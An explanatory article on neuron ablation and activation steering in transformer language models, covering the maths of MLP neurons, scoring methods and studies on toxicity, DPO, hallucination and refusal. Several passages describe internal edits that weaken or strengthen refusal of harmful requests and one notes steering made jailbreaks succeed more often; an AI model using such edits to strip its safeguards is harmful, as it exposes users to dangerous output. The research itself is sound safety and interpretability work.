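# Activation steering and neuron ablation as ways of controlling language model behaviour

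## Neurons, hidden states and what counts as control

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. Developers mostly change a model's behaviour by rewording its prompt or by training it further, which permanently alters its weights. They can also leave the weights as they are and use a few lines of code to change some of the activations while the model runs.

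The two main ways to edit a model's internal activity are neuron ablation, which switches off individual units in the network, and activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden state or removes a component from it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that a prompt has no setting for the strength of a behaviour and fine-tuning needs extra training, whereas steering has an adjustable strength and leaves the weights unchanged. Ablation and steering can be compared by how well they control behaviour and how much else in the model they disturb.

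### One token through one layer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of identically designed layers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer then adjusts that vector. The vector at each token position is called the hidden state or, in many papers, the residual stream. In the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), this vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers.

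Each layer makes two additions to it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) lay out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The attention block gathers information from the hidden states at this position and earlier ones, and adds the resulting vector to the hidden state. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network) then works on this one position alone and adds a second vector:

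h′ = h + Attention(h and the hidden states before it)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Models also rescale the hidden state before each block, a step these equations leave out. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because each block adds its output to the hidden state, a vector added at layer 5 is still in the sum at layer 12 unless a block in between adds its opposite. An edit in the middle of the network can therefore reach the output directly, and it also changes the input to every later block.

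Inside the MLP, a first matrix multiplies the hidden state and produces a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In the small GPT-2 the list has 3,072 entries. A simple nonlinear function f acts on each entry separately, and the results are the activations of the layer's neurons, one value per neuron for each token. A second matrix then brings the list back down to 768 numbers. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the output as a sum over neurons:

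MLP(x) = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the hidden state that enters the MLP, kᵢ is the pattern of weights that neuron i matches against x, and mᵢ is the neuron's activation. The write vector vᵢ is what the neuron adds to the hidden state. The activation changes from token to token, while the write vector is fixed after training. Many papers call vᵢ the "value vector", a name that goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treated the whole MLP as a memory with keys to match and values to return.

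Newer models such as Llama and OLMo compute a neuron's activation in a more complicated way. As *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes, each neuron computes two values from the hidden state, passes one through a smooth nonlinearity, and multiplies the result by the other. The product is the activation. As in older models, it scales a fixed write vector, and the layer sums these scaled vectors.

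Geva and colleagues show that, in the final scoring step, a neuron multiplies the unnormalised probability of each token w by exp(mᵢ e_w · vᵢ), where e_w is the vector that stands for that token in the output matrix. The write vector therefore determines which tokens the neuron favours, and the activation determines how strongly. One write vector in GPT-2 most favours "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Not all write vectors favour such closely related tokens. Graduate students who inspected the 30 top tokens for each of a sample of GPT-2's write vectors could fit 37% of the tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

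In the sum, changing one neuron's activation from m to m* moves the hidden state at that layer by (m* − m)v, and setting the activation to zero subtracts mv. Both edits move the hidden state along a line that training has already fixed.

### Why the axes matter for neurons

The case for treating neurons as natural units rests on that nonlinear function. If the MLP were just two matrices in a row, one could rotate the list of numbers between them, undo the rotation in the second matrix, and get the same output, so no single entry would be special. The nonlinearity prevents this because its effect depends on the axes. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The neurons therefore form a "privileged basis", a set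 of axes singled out by the architecture, which gives some reason to expect the model's features to line up with them.

No comparable function acts on the coordinates of the hidden state. Attention and the MLP both read it and add to it through matrices, so one could rotate the hidden state and adjust every matrix to match without changing what the model computes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) did this to a 200-million-parameter model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They first altered the model's rescaling step to treat all axes alike, then applied the rotation, and the model's error barely changed.

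Trained models are messier than the argument suggests. In the same study, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 hidden-state coordinates in a typical layer took on extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues suspect Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it rescales the update to each weight separately, though they stop short of calling the matter settled. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, put a size on the preference. They paired each hidden-state coordinate in one model with its best-correlated coordinate in another and measured the correlation on fresh sentences. It averaged 0.27, against 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap appeared in all 12 pairs of models, but the best rotation they could find did far better than the native axes. "No preferred axes" is thus an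 approximation, and for most purposes a good one. (De Varda and colleagues use the word "neuron" for a hidden-state coordinate; here it always means a unit inside the MLP.)

The difference matters in practice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that accounts for its choice between singular and plural verbs. The set was about a hundredth as large when the units were neuron activations as when they were coordinates of the MLP's output, even though a single matrix maps the activations to that output.

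### Directions and projections

Single coordinates of the hidden state mean little, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a unit vector û along which some property of the text, such as toxicity, varies. The projection û · h, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, measures how far the hidden state h extends along û. Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the length of h, so it ranges from −1 to 1 and does not depend on that length.

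If a hidden state had only two numbers, h = (4, 3), and the toxicity direction were û = (0.6, 0.8), the projection of h onto û would be 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The length of h is 5, so the cosine similarity would be 4.8 / 5 = 0.96, and h would point in nearly the same direction as û. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly perpendicular. With 768 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically around 0.04 in size, so a value of 0.2 is very unlikely to arise by chance, even though it would indicate only weak alignment in two dimensions.

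Now suppose a neuron with write vector (1, 0) and activation 2 contributed to that hidden state. Zeroing the neuron leaves (2, 3), whose projection on û is 3.6, so the toxicity reading falls by a quarter. The edit moves the hidden state at an angle to û, which disturbs whatever else varies along its path. Subtracting 4.8û would reduce the reading to zero while moving the hidden state only along û.

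The example assumes that û is the right direction and that toxicity has only one, so it may overstate the advantage of directions. Researchers have to estimate a direction from examples, whereas they can read a neuron's write vector directly from the weights. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated features, probably because models store more features than they have neurons (superposition), so a neuron may not correspond to any single behaviour.

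### Reading a property and changing it

Researchers usually test whether a hidden state carries some property by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this is why researchers typically follow probing with an intervention.

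A probe can recover the right answer from a model's hidden states far more often than the model gives it. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested whether models can identify who is to leave in sentences like "John promised Mary to leave". The answer is John, but Mary is the nearer noun. On these items a small model, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, answered correctly 25% of the time, worse than guessing between two names, while a probe on its hidden states reached 90%. The test has only 48 items, half of them of this harder type, and the probe score is the best over many layers, so the exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. The much larger Qwen3-14B Instruct showed the same pattern when it had to choose a paraphrase, answering 58% correctly while the probe scored 100%.

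People take different risks after a loss that is still open on paper than after one they have settled. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for an internal counterpart of this distinction in Gemma 3 4B and tested whether they could use it to steer the model. From 756 matched pairs of prompts, they computed a difference-in-means direction, the average activation on "settled" prompts minus the average on "open" ones. The direction separated new prompts well. They then added it to the model's activations at several positive and negative strengths while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The mean wager rose by about 7 francs at strength +50 and by about 12 at −50, whereas effective steering would have moved it in opposite directions. Testing only how well the direction separated prompts would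 have missed this failure. However, they steered at only one layer, and another might have worked better. Roughly a quarter of the prompts also gave no usable comparison.

### Five tests of control

Edits that change a model's output are easy to find. Whether an edit counts as control depends on how large its effect is, whether it can raise a behaviour as well as lower it, whether it leaves other behaviours unchanged, whether the output stays coherent, and whether the effect transfers to new prompts.

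The size of a steering effect means little without a comparison, since almost any large enough disturbance will change a model's output. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a shift of 9.1 percentage points on 617 held-out questions when steering along a direction tied to correct answers. Random and perpendicular directions had no significant effect. The 9.1 points are the difference between the strongest negative and strongest positive steering. Many other papers measure from the unmodified model, which would give a smaller figure for the same edit.

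Damaging a model can suppress a behaviour by accident, but is less likely to produce one on demand. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures both effects: the share of prompts where steering produces an otherwise absent behaviour, and the share where removing a direction eliminates it. Both measures count an answer only if it stays coherent. Zeroing a neuron can push behaviour in only one direction, but its activation can also be set to other values. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activation of a single neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by factors from 0 to 2. In most of 50 questions about state capitals, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the name of the state.

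Specificity is the degree to which an edit changes only its target. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) divide it into three parts. Their main example is models that refuse harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. An edit that fixes this should preserve the model's general abilities (general specificity), its refusal of harmful requests (control specificity), and its refusal of those requests when they are wrapped in a jailbreak, a prompt built to get around safeguards (robust specificity). The five steering methods they tested largely preserved general and control specificity but failed on robust specificity, as jailbreaks worked substantially more often on the steered models.

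Coherence, meaning whether the text stays fluent and on topic, can collapse even when the target behaviour scores well. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted answers, and were also far less relevant to the question. Some scoring schemes penalise such failures. The rating scale in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) counts an answer as successful only if the target concept is present and the answer still fits the prompt. Yang and colleagues rate concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 2 and take the harmonic mean, so a zero on any one makes the score zero.

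Transfer matters because researchers build edits from a limited set of examples. Yang and colleagues tested edits in English and then in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For a plain difference-in-means vector on Gemma-2-2B-it, the gain in the target concept was almost identical, at 0.314 points in English and 0.309 in the other languages. But the loss of fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58, which measuring only the target concept would not have revealed.

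Yang and colleagues found that when a method has an adjustable strength, its side effects generally grow with its intended effect. Comparing a weak neuron edit with a strong directional one, or the reverse, is therefore a poor way to judge which method is better. It is more useful to compare their side effects when both change the behaviour by the same amount.

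## How neuron ablation works

To ablate neurons, researchers first choose a behaviour, such as refusing a request or making up an answer. They score every neuron by how strongly it relates to that behaviour, then replace the activations of the highest-scoring neurons with a neutral value while the model runs. They then check whether this changes the output more than ablating randomly chosen neurons in the same way. Two reasonable scoring methods can identify almost entirely different neurons, and the choice of replacement value affects how much the edit damages unrelated behaviour.

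### Scoring and selecting neurons

The simplest score is the difference in mean activation. Researchers run the model on contrast pairs, which are matched examples with and without the behaviour, and subtract one average from the other:

sᵢ = (mean of mᵢ with the behaviour) − (mean of mᵢ without it)

This score doesn't account for what the neuron writes. A neuron can be much more active on toxic text and still have a tiny write vector, or one unrelated to toxicity. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first problem by measuring the length of each neuron's contribution relative to the whole MLP output, |mᵢ|‖vᵢ‖ / ‖MLP(x)‖, but this measure still leaves out the direction in which the neuron writes.

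A second score uses only the direction. Researchers train a probe for the behaviour, take its direction û, and compute the cosine similarity with each write vector:

cos(vᵢ, û) = (vᵢ · û) / ‖vᵢ‖

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, ranked neurons in GPT-2 medium this way to find those most aligned with toxicity. Given the probe, the score vᵢ · û can be computed from the weights alone, but a neuron can have a high score and rarely be active. Multiplying the score by the neuron's activation mᵢ gives mᵢ(vᵢ · û), the amount the neuron adds along û on a particular token.

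Neither score is based on the model's output. The direct way to measure each neuron's effect on the output is to ablate the neurons one at a time and record how much worse the model's predictions become. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) did this for the last MLP layer of several models to find neurons that affect rare words. But Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so testing them all this way takes a lot of compute.

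Gradients can estimate the effect of ablating a neuron without running the ablation. The gradient ∂P/∂mᵢ measures how quickly the probability P of an answer changes as the neuron's activation mᵢ changes, and a single backward pass through the model computes it for every neuron. Multiplying it by mᵢ estimates how much P would fall if the neuron were set to zero, but the estimate is accurate only if P changes linearly with mᵢ. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and the answer has a probability of 0.9. If the probability stays flat until the activation falls below 1 and then drops to 0.3 at zero, the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero too, even though ablating the neuron would lower the probability by 0.6.

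Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along the whole path from zero to the actual activation. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, define the score as:

Attr(i) = mᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αmᵢ)/∂mᵢ dα

Computed exactly, this score equals P(mᵢ) − P(0), the drop in probability from zeroing that one neuron. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps. *Truth Neurons* (2025) applies the same idea to units in both MLP and attention blocks. Gradient scores can still miss neurons that control a behaviour.

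Researchers then decide how many neurons to keep. Dai and colleagues wrote several prompts for each fact and, for each prompt, kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the maximum. Of these, they kept only the neurons that most of the prompts shared, and adjusted the cut-off until an average of two to five remained. They reasoned that different wordings of a fact should share the neurons for that fact but not those for grammar or vocabulary.

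Sparse logistic regression does the scoring and the selecting together. It predicts the behaviour from the contributions x of all neurons at once, Pr(behaviour | x) = σ(θ · x), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the weights θ that minimise:

prediction error + λ Σ|θᵢ|

The second term, called an L1 penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues used this method to look for neurons that predict hallucination, meaning confident false answers. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. In each of six models, fewer than 0.1% of neurons had positive weights. For Gemma 3 27B, a classifier built on these neurons was right 83.6% of the time on new trivia answers, compared with 65.2% for one built on the same number of random neurons.

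When several neurons carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest more or less arbitrarily. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B with three sets of questions. Of the 22 neurons they found, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the method had left out. Zeroing the nine neurons from the trivia questions lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues say this confirms that the neurons have a causal effect, but the gap over random neurons is only one percentage point, and their significance test compares the ablated model with the intact one rather than with the random control. The change is also in the wrong direction for reducing hallucination, since the model became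 less accurate.

The selected neurons may also be specific to one kind of question. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained such classifiers on five models in six domains, including law, finance and science. The classifiers scored a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one 78% of the time in the domain they were trained on and 56% of the time in other domains. Chance would be 50%.

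### Replacing the activations

The MLP's output is a sum over neurons, so replacing neuron i's activation mᵢ with a new value m* changes the hidden state by (m* − mᵢ)vᵢ. With m* = 0, the change is −mᵢvᵢ. Some models rescale the MLP's output or the resulting sum, and in those models the formula holds just before the rescaling. Zeroing several neurons in one layer subtracts the sum of their contributions. When the neurons are in different layers, the earlier edits change the input to the later neurons, so mᵢ for a later neuron is its activation after those edits.

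Setting a neuron's activation to zero removes only what the neuron contributes on that token. If the activation is already zero, nothing changes. If it is 3 on one token and 0.1 on the next, the edit is thirty times as large on the first.

The effect of zeroing a neuron also depends on the sign of its activation. Take a neuron whose write vector has a projection of 0.5 on a toxicity direction. If its activation is 2, zeroing it lowers the toxicity reading by 1. If its activation is −0.1, zeroing it raises the reading by 0.05, because the neuron was slightly reducing it. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, is a smooth relative of ReLU that can output values as low as about −0.17, and activations in gated neurons can be much more negative. Yang, Sondej and colleagues found that many of the neurons most aligned with toxicity had slightly negative activations on average, so they also ran a version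 of their ablation that left those neurons unchanged.

Zero is only one of the possible replacements:

| Replacement | New activation | Change in the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −mᵢvᵢ |
| Mean | μᵢ, the neuron's average over a dataset | (μᵢ − mᵢ)vᵢ |
| Resampled | mᵢ′, its activation on another input | (mᵢ′ − mᵢ)vᵢ |
| Scaled | αmᵢ, for a chosen factor α | (α − 1)mᵢvᵢ |

All four methods move the hidden state along the neuron's write vector and differ only in how far they move it. Any of them can put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use, and the later layers, which were trained on normal states, may then behave erratically. This makes it hard to tell whether a behaviour changed because the neuron mattered or because the edit disrupted something else.

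Setting a neuron to zero gives it an abnormal value if its activation is usually near 3. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared zero and mean replacement for whole attention heads and MLPs. With zeros, the stripped-down model had to keep more of its components to perform well. The mean preserves a neuron's usual contribution, but if the neuron switches between −2 and 2, its mean of 0 may be a value it never takes. A resampled activation is a value the neuron does produce, but it carries information about an unrelated text and may be inconsistent with the activations around it. Scaling by a large factor can take a neuron well beyond its usual range. Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of their hallucination neurons by factors from 0 to 3, and models generally became more willing to accept false premises and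 harmful instructions as the factor rose. But in some models this willingness dipped at intermediate factors, and they suspect that the edit had pushed the model into unfamiliar states.

One response is to search for the constant replacement that harms the model least. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) starts from the mean and adjusts it to minimise the model's error. The remaining damage is then more likely to come from losing the component's information. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes the same technique.

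Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed a cheaper option called peak ablation. They sort a unit's activations into narrow bins and replace the activation with the midpoint of the fullest bin, on the theory that units rest at a default value and depart from it when they detect something. Their units were dimensions of the attention heads' output, not MLP neurons. They picked units at random, ablated more and more of them, and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly. The results with half the units ablated were:

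| Replacement | Mistral 7B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1% | 55.1% |
| Peak | 51.3% | 44.5% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 42.4% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 41.8% |
| Resampled (three versions) | 18–27% | 26–30% |

Peak ablation did best here, but only narrowly, and for OPT its lead is about as large as the variation between random selections of units. In the text model RoBERTa with 90% of units ablated, it scored lower than zero ablation, at 6.4% against 11.2%. Resampling's poor performance is clearer, although Pochinkov and colleagues drew the new activations from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which is harsher than taking them from a similar prompt. Because they chose units at random, the experiment measures how much unintended damage each replacement does, not how well it controls a behaviour.

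### Early neuron studies

Interest in controlling text through single units predates today's models. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment. On its own, this unit classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised that only to 92.9%. When they fixed the unit at +1 or −1, rather than removing it, the model wrote positive or negative reviews, though the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences. They showed sample reviews but gave no success rate.

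Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, removed both individual units and directions that combine many units from LSTM translation models. They ranked units by how closely they matched units in separately trained models. Zeroing the top 50 of the 500 units in the layer they studied lowered BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 to 3 points for the bottom 50. Removing five of the combined directions lowered it by 15 points.

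Bau and colleagues controlled translations by setting a unit's activation to μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂), where μ₁ is its average for the property to be replaced, μ₂ is its average for the desired property, and β is an adjustable number. A negative β moves the activation from μ₁ towards μ₂. Changing one unit turned past tense into present in 67% of cases. The best success rates were 37% for grammatical number and 21% for gender, even with five units, and adding more did not help. Bau and colleagues suspect that these properties are spread over more of the network.

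Dai and colleagues brought the idea to transformers by studying BERT, a model that fills in blanks, using 27,738 facts such as the capital of Ireland. They found about four neurons for each fact. Zeroing these neurons cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen by raw activation cut the probability by only 1.5%.

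The 29% cut is relative, so an answer with a probability of 0.9 would fall to 0.64 and remain the model's first choice. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, found the same pattern when they applied the method to grammar. In BERT they located a neuron associated with the plural words "these" and "those", and zeroing it made plural words less likely. But in four tests of whether the model chose the right word for a noun, editing such neurons lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which is not a plural word but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons store patterns of which words go together rather than knowledge. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.7%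 to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

### Which scores find neurons that matter

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, July 2026) compared seven ways of choosing what to ablate. It ablates rows of weights, each of which produces one output number of a linear layer in attention or the MLP. In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation is the product of two such numbers, so zeroing either row zeroes the neuron. On Llama 3.1 8B, 78% of the rows that one of the best scoring methods ranked in its top 1% for refusal produce one of these two numbers, so the edit to that model is mostly neuron ablation.

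They first tested whether each score could identify rows that a model can do without. They zeroed the 30% of rows that a score ranked least important and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. On Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity was 98 with integrated gradients and 830 with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces an output back through the layers and divides the credit among their inputs. Combining the two rankings lowered it to 66, while ranking by average activation size gave about 140,000. Even the best result left the model badly damaged, with an average accuracy of 39% on eight standard tasks. The scores that do not trace the output left accuracy at about 28%, no better than guessing.

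Even so, Eswar and colleagues got almost the same ranking by activation size from 8 text samples as from 128, while the ranking by LRP varied more than that of any other score they compared. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that its top neurons matter.

In the second test, Eswar and colleagues tested whether ablation could make models refuse harmful requests. Removing neurons can add a behaviour if those neurons were suppressing it. They looked for rows that favoured openings such as "Sure" over openings such as "Unfortunately", and that did so more strongly on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones. They ranked rows lower if they were important for ordinary text, then zeroed the top 0.5% to 15%. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this raised the refusal rate for prompts about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%, from 49% in the case of hate. The model refused at most 8% of the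 matched harmless prompts.

To check that the particular rows mattered and not just their layers, they zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer:

| Harm category | Rows chosen by LRP | Random rows, same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

These gaps are far too large for general damage to explain. The refusal rates may somewhat overstate the effect, since each comes from the best of 36 or more settings, but neighbouring settings usually gave rates within 10 to 20 points of the best.

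Choosing rows by activation size had the opposite effect, cutting refusal of hateful prompts from 49% to 12%. This is not evidence against choosing by the difference in mean activation, because the audit's activation score used only the average size of the activations and did not compare harmful with harmless prompts. The gradient and LRP scores included that comparison.

The edits for hate and crime also lowered accuracy on grade-school maths problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. On a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, wrongful refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Medical and legal prompts required zeroing up to about 10% of all rows, after which the model could barely do maths.

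Integrated gradients and LRP both identified rows that could be used to produce refusal, but the rows they shared made up only 3% to 6% of their two top lists combined. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found much closer agreement on a grammatical task in the small model Pythia 1B, where integrated gradients and a relative of LRP shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. The difference may arise because more alternative sets of rows can produce refusal. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim that their chosen rows are sufficient to change the behaviour, but not that they are necessary or the only ones that would work.

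## A test on toxicity: removing neurons, shifting a direction

Eswar and colleagues compared ablation with random ablation. A series of studies on toxic language also compared ablation with steering, using the same model, prompts and scoring. These studies were designed to explain how direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common kind of safety training, works. DPO fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and uses a reference copy of the original model to keep the new model from drifting too far.

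### The case for a few toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and about 98,000 neurons. They first trained a probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's last-layer hidden states. The probe correctly classified 94% of comments it had not seen. They then selected the 128 neurons whose write vectors aligned best with the probe's direction and treated these as toxic. The top one promotes swear words, while another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant" and "nonsense".

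Lee and colleagues gave the model 1,199 prompts known to draw out extremely toxic text. Perspective API, an automatic rater from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. DPO lowered the average score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the toxic write vectors were still there, but the toxic neurons had become less active. They concluded that many tiny weight changes together shift the hidden state away from the patterns that activate these neurons.

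They supported this by reversing the effect. They took the seven neurons most aligned with the probe and multiplied their input weights by ten. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, and perplexity did not get worse. So the neurons can still produce toxic text when activated strongly enough. But this is weaker evidence that DPO works by reducing their activation, because a tenfold boost might restore toxicity regardless of how DPO had reduced it.

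### Zeroing the toxic neurons

If DPO lowers toxicity by reducing the activation of toxic neurons, then zeroing those neurons in the original model should work about as well. *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024; first released as *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*) tested this on GPT-2 medium with the same prompts and scorer. Zeroing the 100 most toxic neurons lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.403, about a fifth of DPO's effect. Zeroing 1,000 lowered it only to 0.436 and did more damage to the model, raising perplexity from 21.7 to 27.3.

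One reason is that only about the first 60 neurons in the ranking have write vectors that promote toxic words. Another is that zeroing a toxic neuron raises the toxicity reading when its activation is negative, and only 36 of the top 128 have positive activations on average. Zeroing only those 36 gave a score of 0.398, compared with 0.409 for all 128, and left perplexity almost unchanged.

When Yang and colleagues left the negatively activated neurons alone, ablating more neurons lowered the toxicity score until it levelled off at about 0.32. Zeroing a neuron can remove its toxic contribution but not reverse it, so the method cannot reduce toxicity further once the positively activated toxic neurons are off. A lower score would require pushing activations below zero or changing neurons whose write vectors point away from toxicity, which this ablation does not touch.

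Lee and colleagues had already tried steering on the same model. They subtracted a scaled vector from the last-layer hidden state at every token:

h′ = h − αw

They used several vectors for w, including the probe's direction and the write vector of the most toxic neuron, and chose the strength α so that perplexity ended up close to its value after DPO. Their results can be set beside the ablations:

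| Edit to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity (Perspective) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Zero 128 toxic neurons | 0.409 | 22.1 |
| Zero the 36 with positive activations | 0.398 | 21.7 |
| Zero 1,000 toxic neurons | 0.436 | 27.3 |
| Subtract the most toxic neuron's write vector | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Subtract the probe direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Subtracting a single neuron's write vector reduced toxicity more than zeroing a group of 128 neurons that included it. Zeroing changes little on tokens where the neuron is inactive, whereas steering subtracts αv on every token. Much of steering's advantage here therefore comes from how much it subtracts and how often, as well as from a better choice of direction.

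The small ablations also raised perplexity less than steering did, so the comparison is not perfectly matched. But zeroing 1,000 neurons raised perplexity more than steering did and reduced toxicity far less, so a stronger ablation of this kind would probably not reduce toxicity as much as steering.

Steering at the last layer is also rather blunt. Almost no computation follows it, so subtracting the vector mostly lowers each token's score in proportion to its alignment with the vector. The tokens most aligned with the probe direction are swear words.

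### The same question in four models

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. Andrew Lee, the lead author of the original claim, was a co-author. They replaced Perspective with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. The unmodified GPT-2 medium averages 0.545 on Detoxify and 0.453 on Perspective, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

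Yang and colleagues also changed the edit to activation patching: for the 256 neurons most aligned with the toxicity probe, they replaced each activation with the neuron's average activation in the DPO-trained model. If a neuron's activation is 0.5 before DPO and 0.4 after it, patching removes a fifth of the neuron's contribution, while zeroing would remove all of it. Patching therefore measures how much of DPO's effect these neurons account for, and it may understate what switching them off could do. In the earlier paper's test on 128 neurons in GPT-2 medium, the two edits gave similar Perspective scores, 0.404 for patching and 0.409 for zeroing. For the larger models, Yang and colleagues report only patching.

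| Toxicity (Detoxify) | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Probe direction subtracted | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Patching the toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and 16.5% in Mistral, but only about 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Subtracting the probe direction reproduced between 50% and 94% of the effect. Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter definition, which counted a neuron as toxic only if at least one of the ten tokens it promoted most was toxic. Only three neurons in Gemma and seven in Llama met this definition, and patching them had almost no effect.

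Steering made some models noticeably worse at predicting text. It raised perplexity from about 22 to 24 in GPT-2 medium, and from 7 to 15 in Llama. DPO raised Llama's perplexity almost as much, but it lowered F1 much less. F1 measures how closely the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences match the real ones, word for word. Llama's F1 was 0.225 before any change, 0.221 after DPO and 0.187 with steering. Steering also raised Gemma's perplexity from about 100 to 250, but the starting value is far worse than that of the older and smaller GPT-2, so something about the test may not suit Gemma.

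### Small shifts in many neurons

If the toxic neurons account for so little, the rest of DPO's effect has to come from somewhere else. Because write vectors barely change during DPO, a neuron's part in lowering the toxicity reading is approximately

Δᵢ = (mᵢ before − mᵢ after)(vᵢ · û)

where û is the probe's direction. In GPT-2 medium, Yang and colleagues found that toxic neurons with reduced positive activations supplied only 4.9% of the total reduction. Across the four models, between 52% and 58% of all neurons shifted in a way that lowered the reading, and the others shifted in a way that raised it. The net effect is what remains after these largely cancel.

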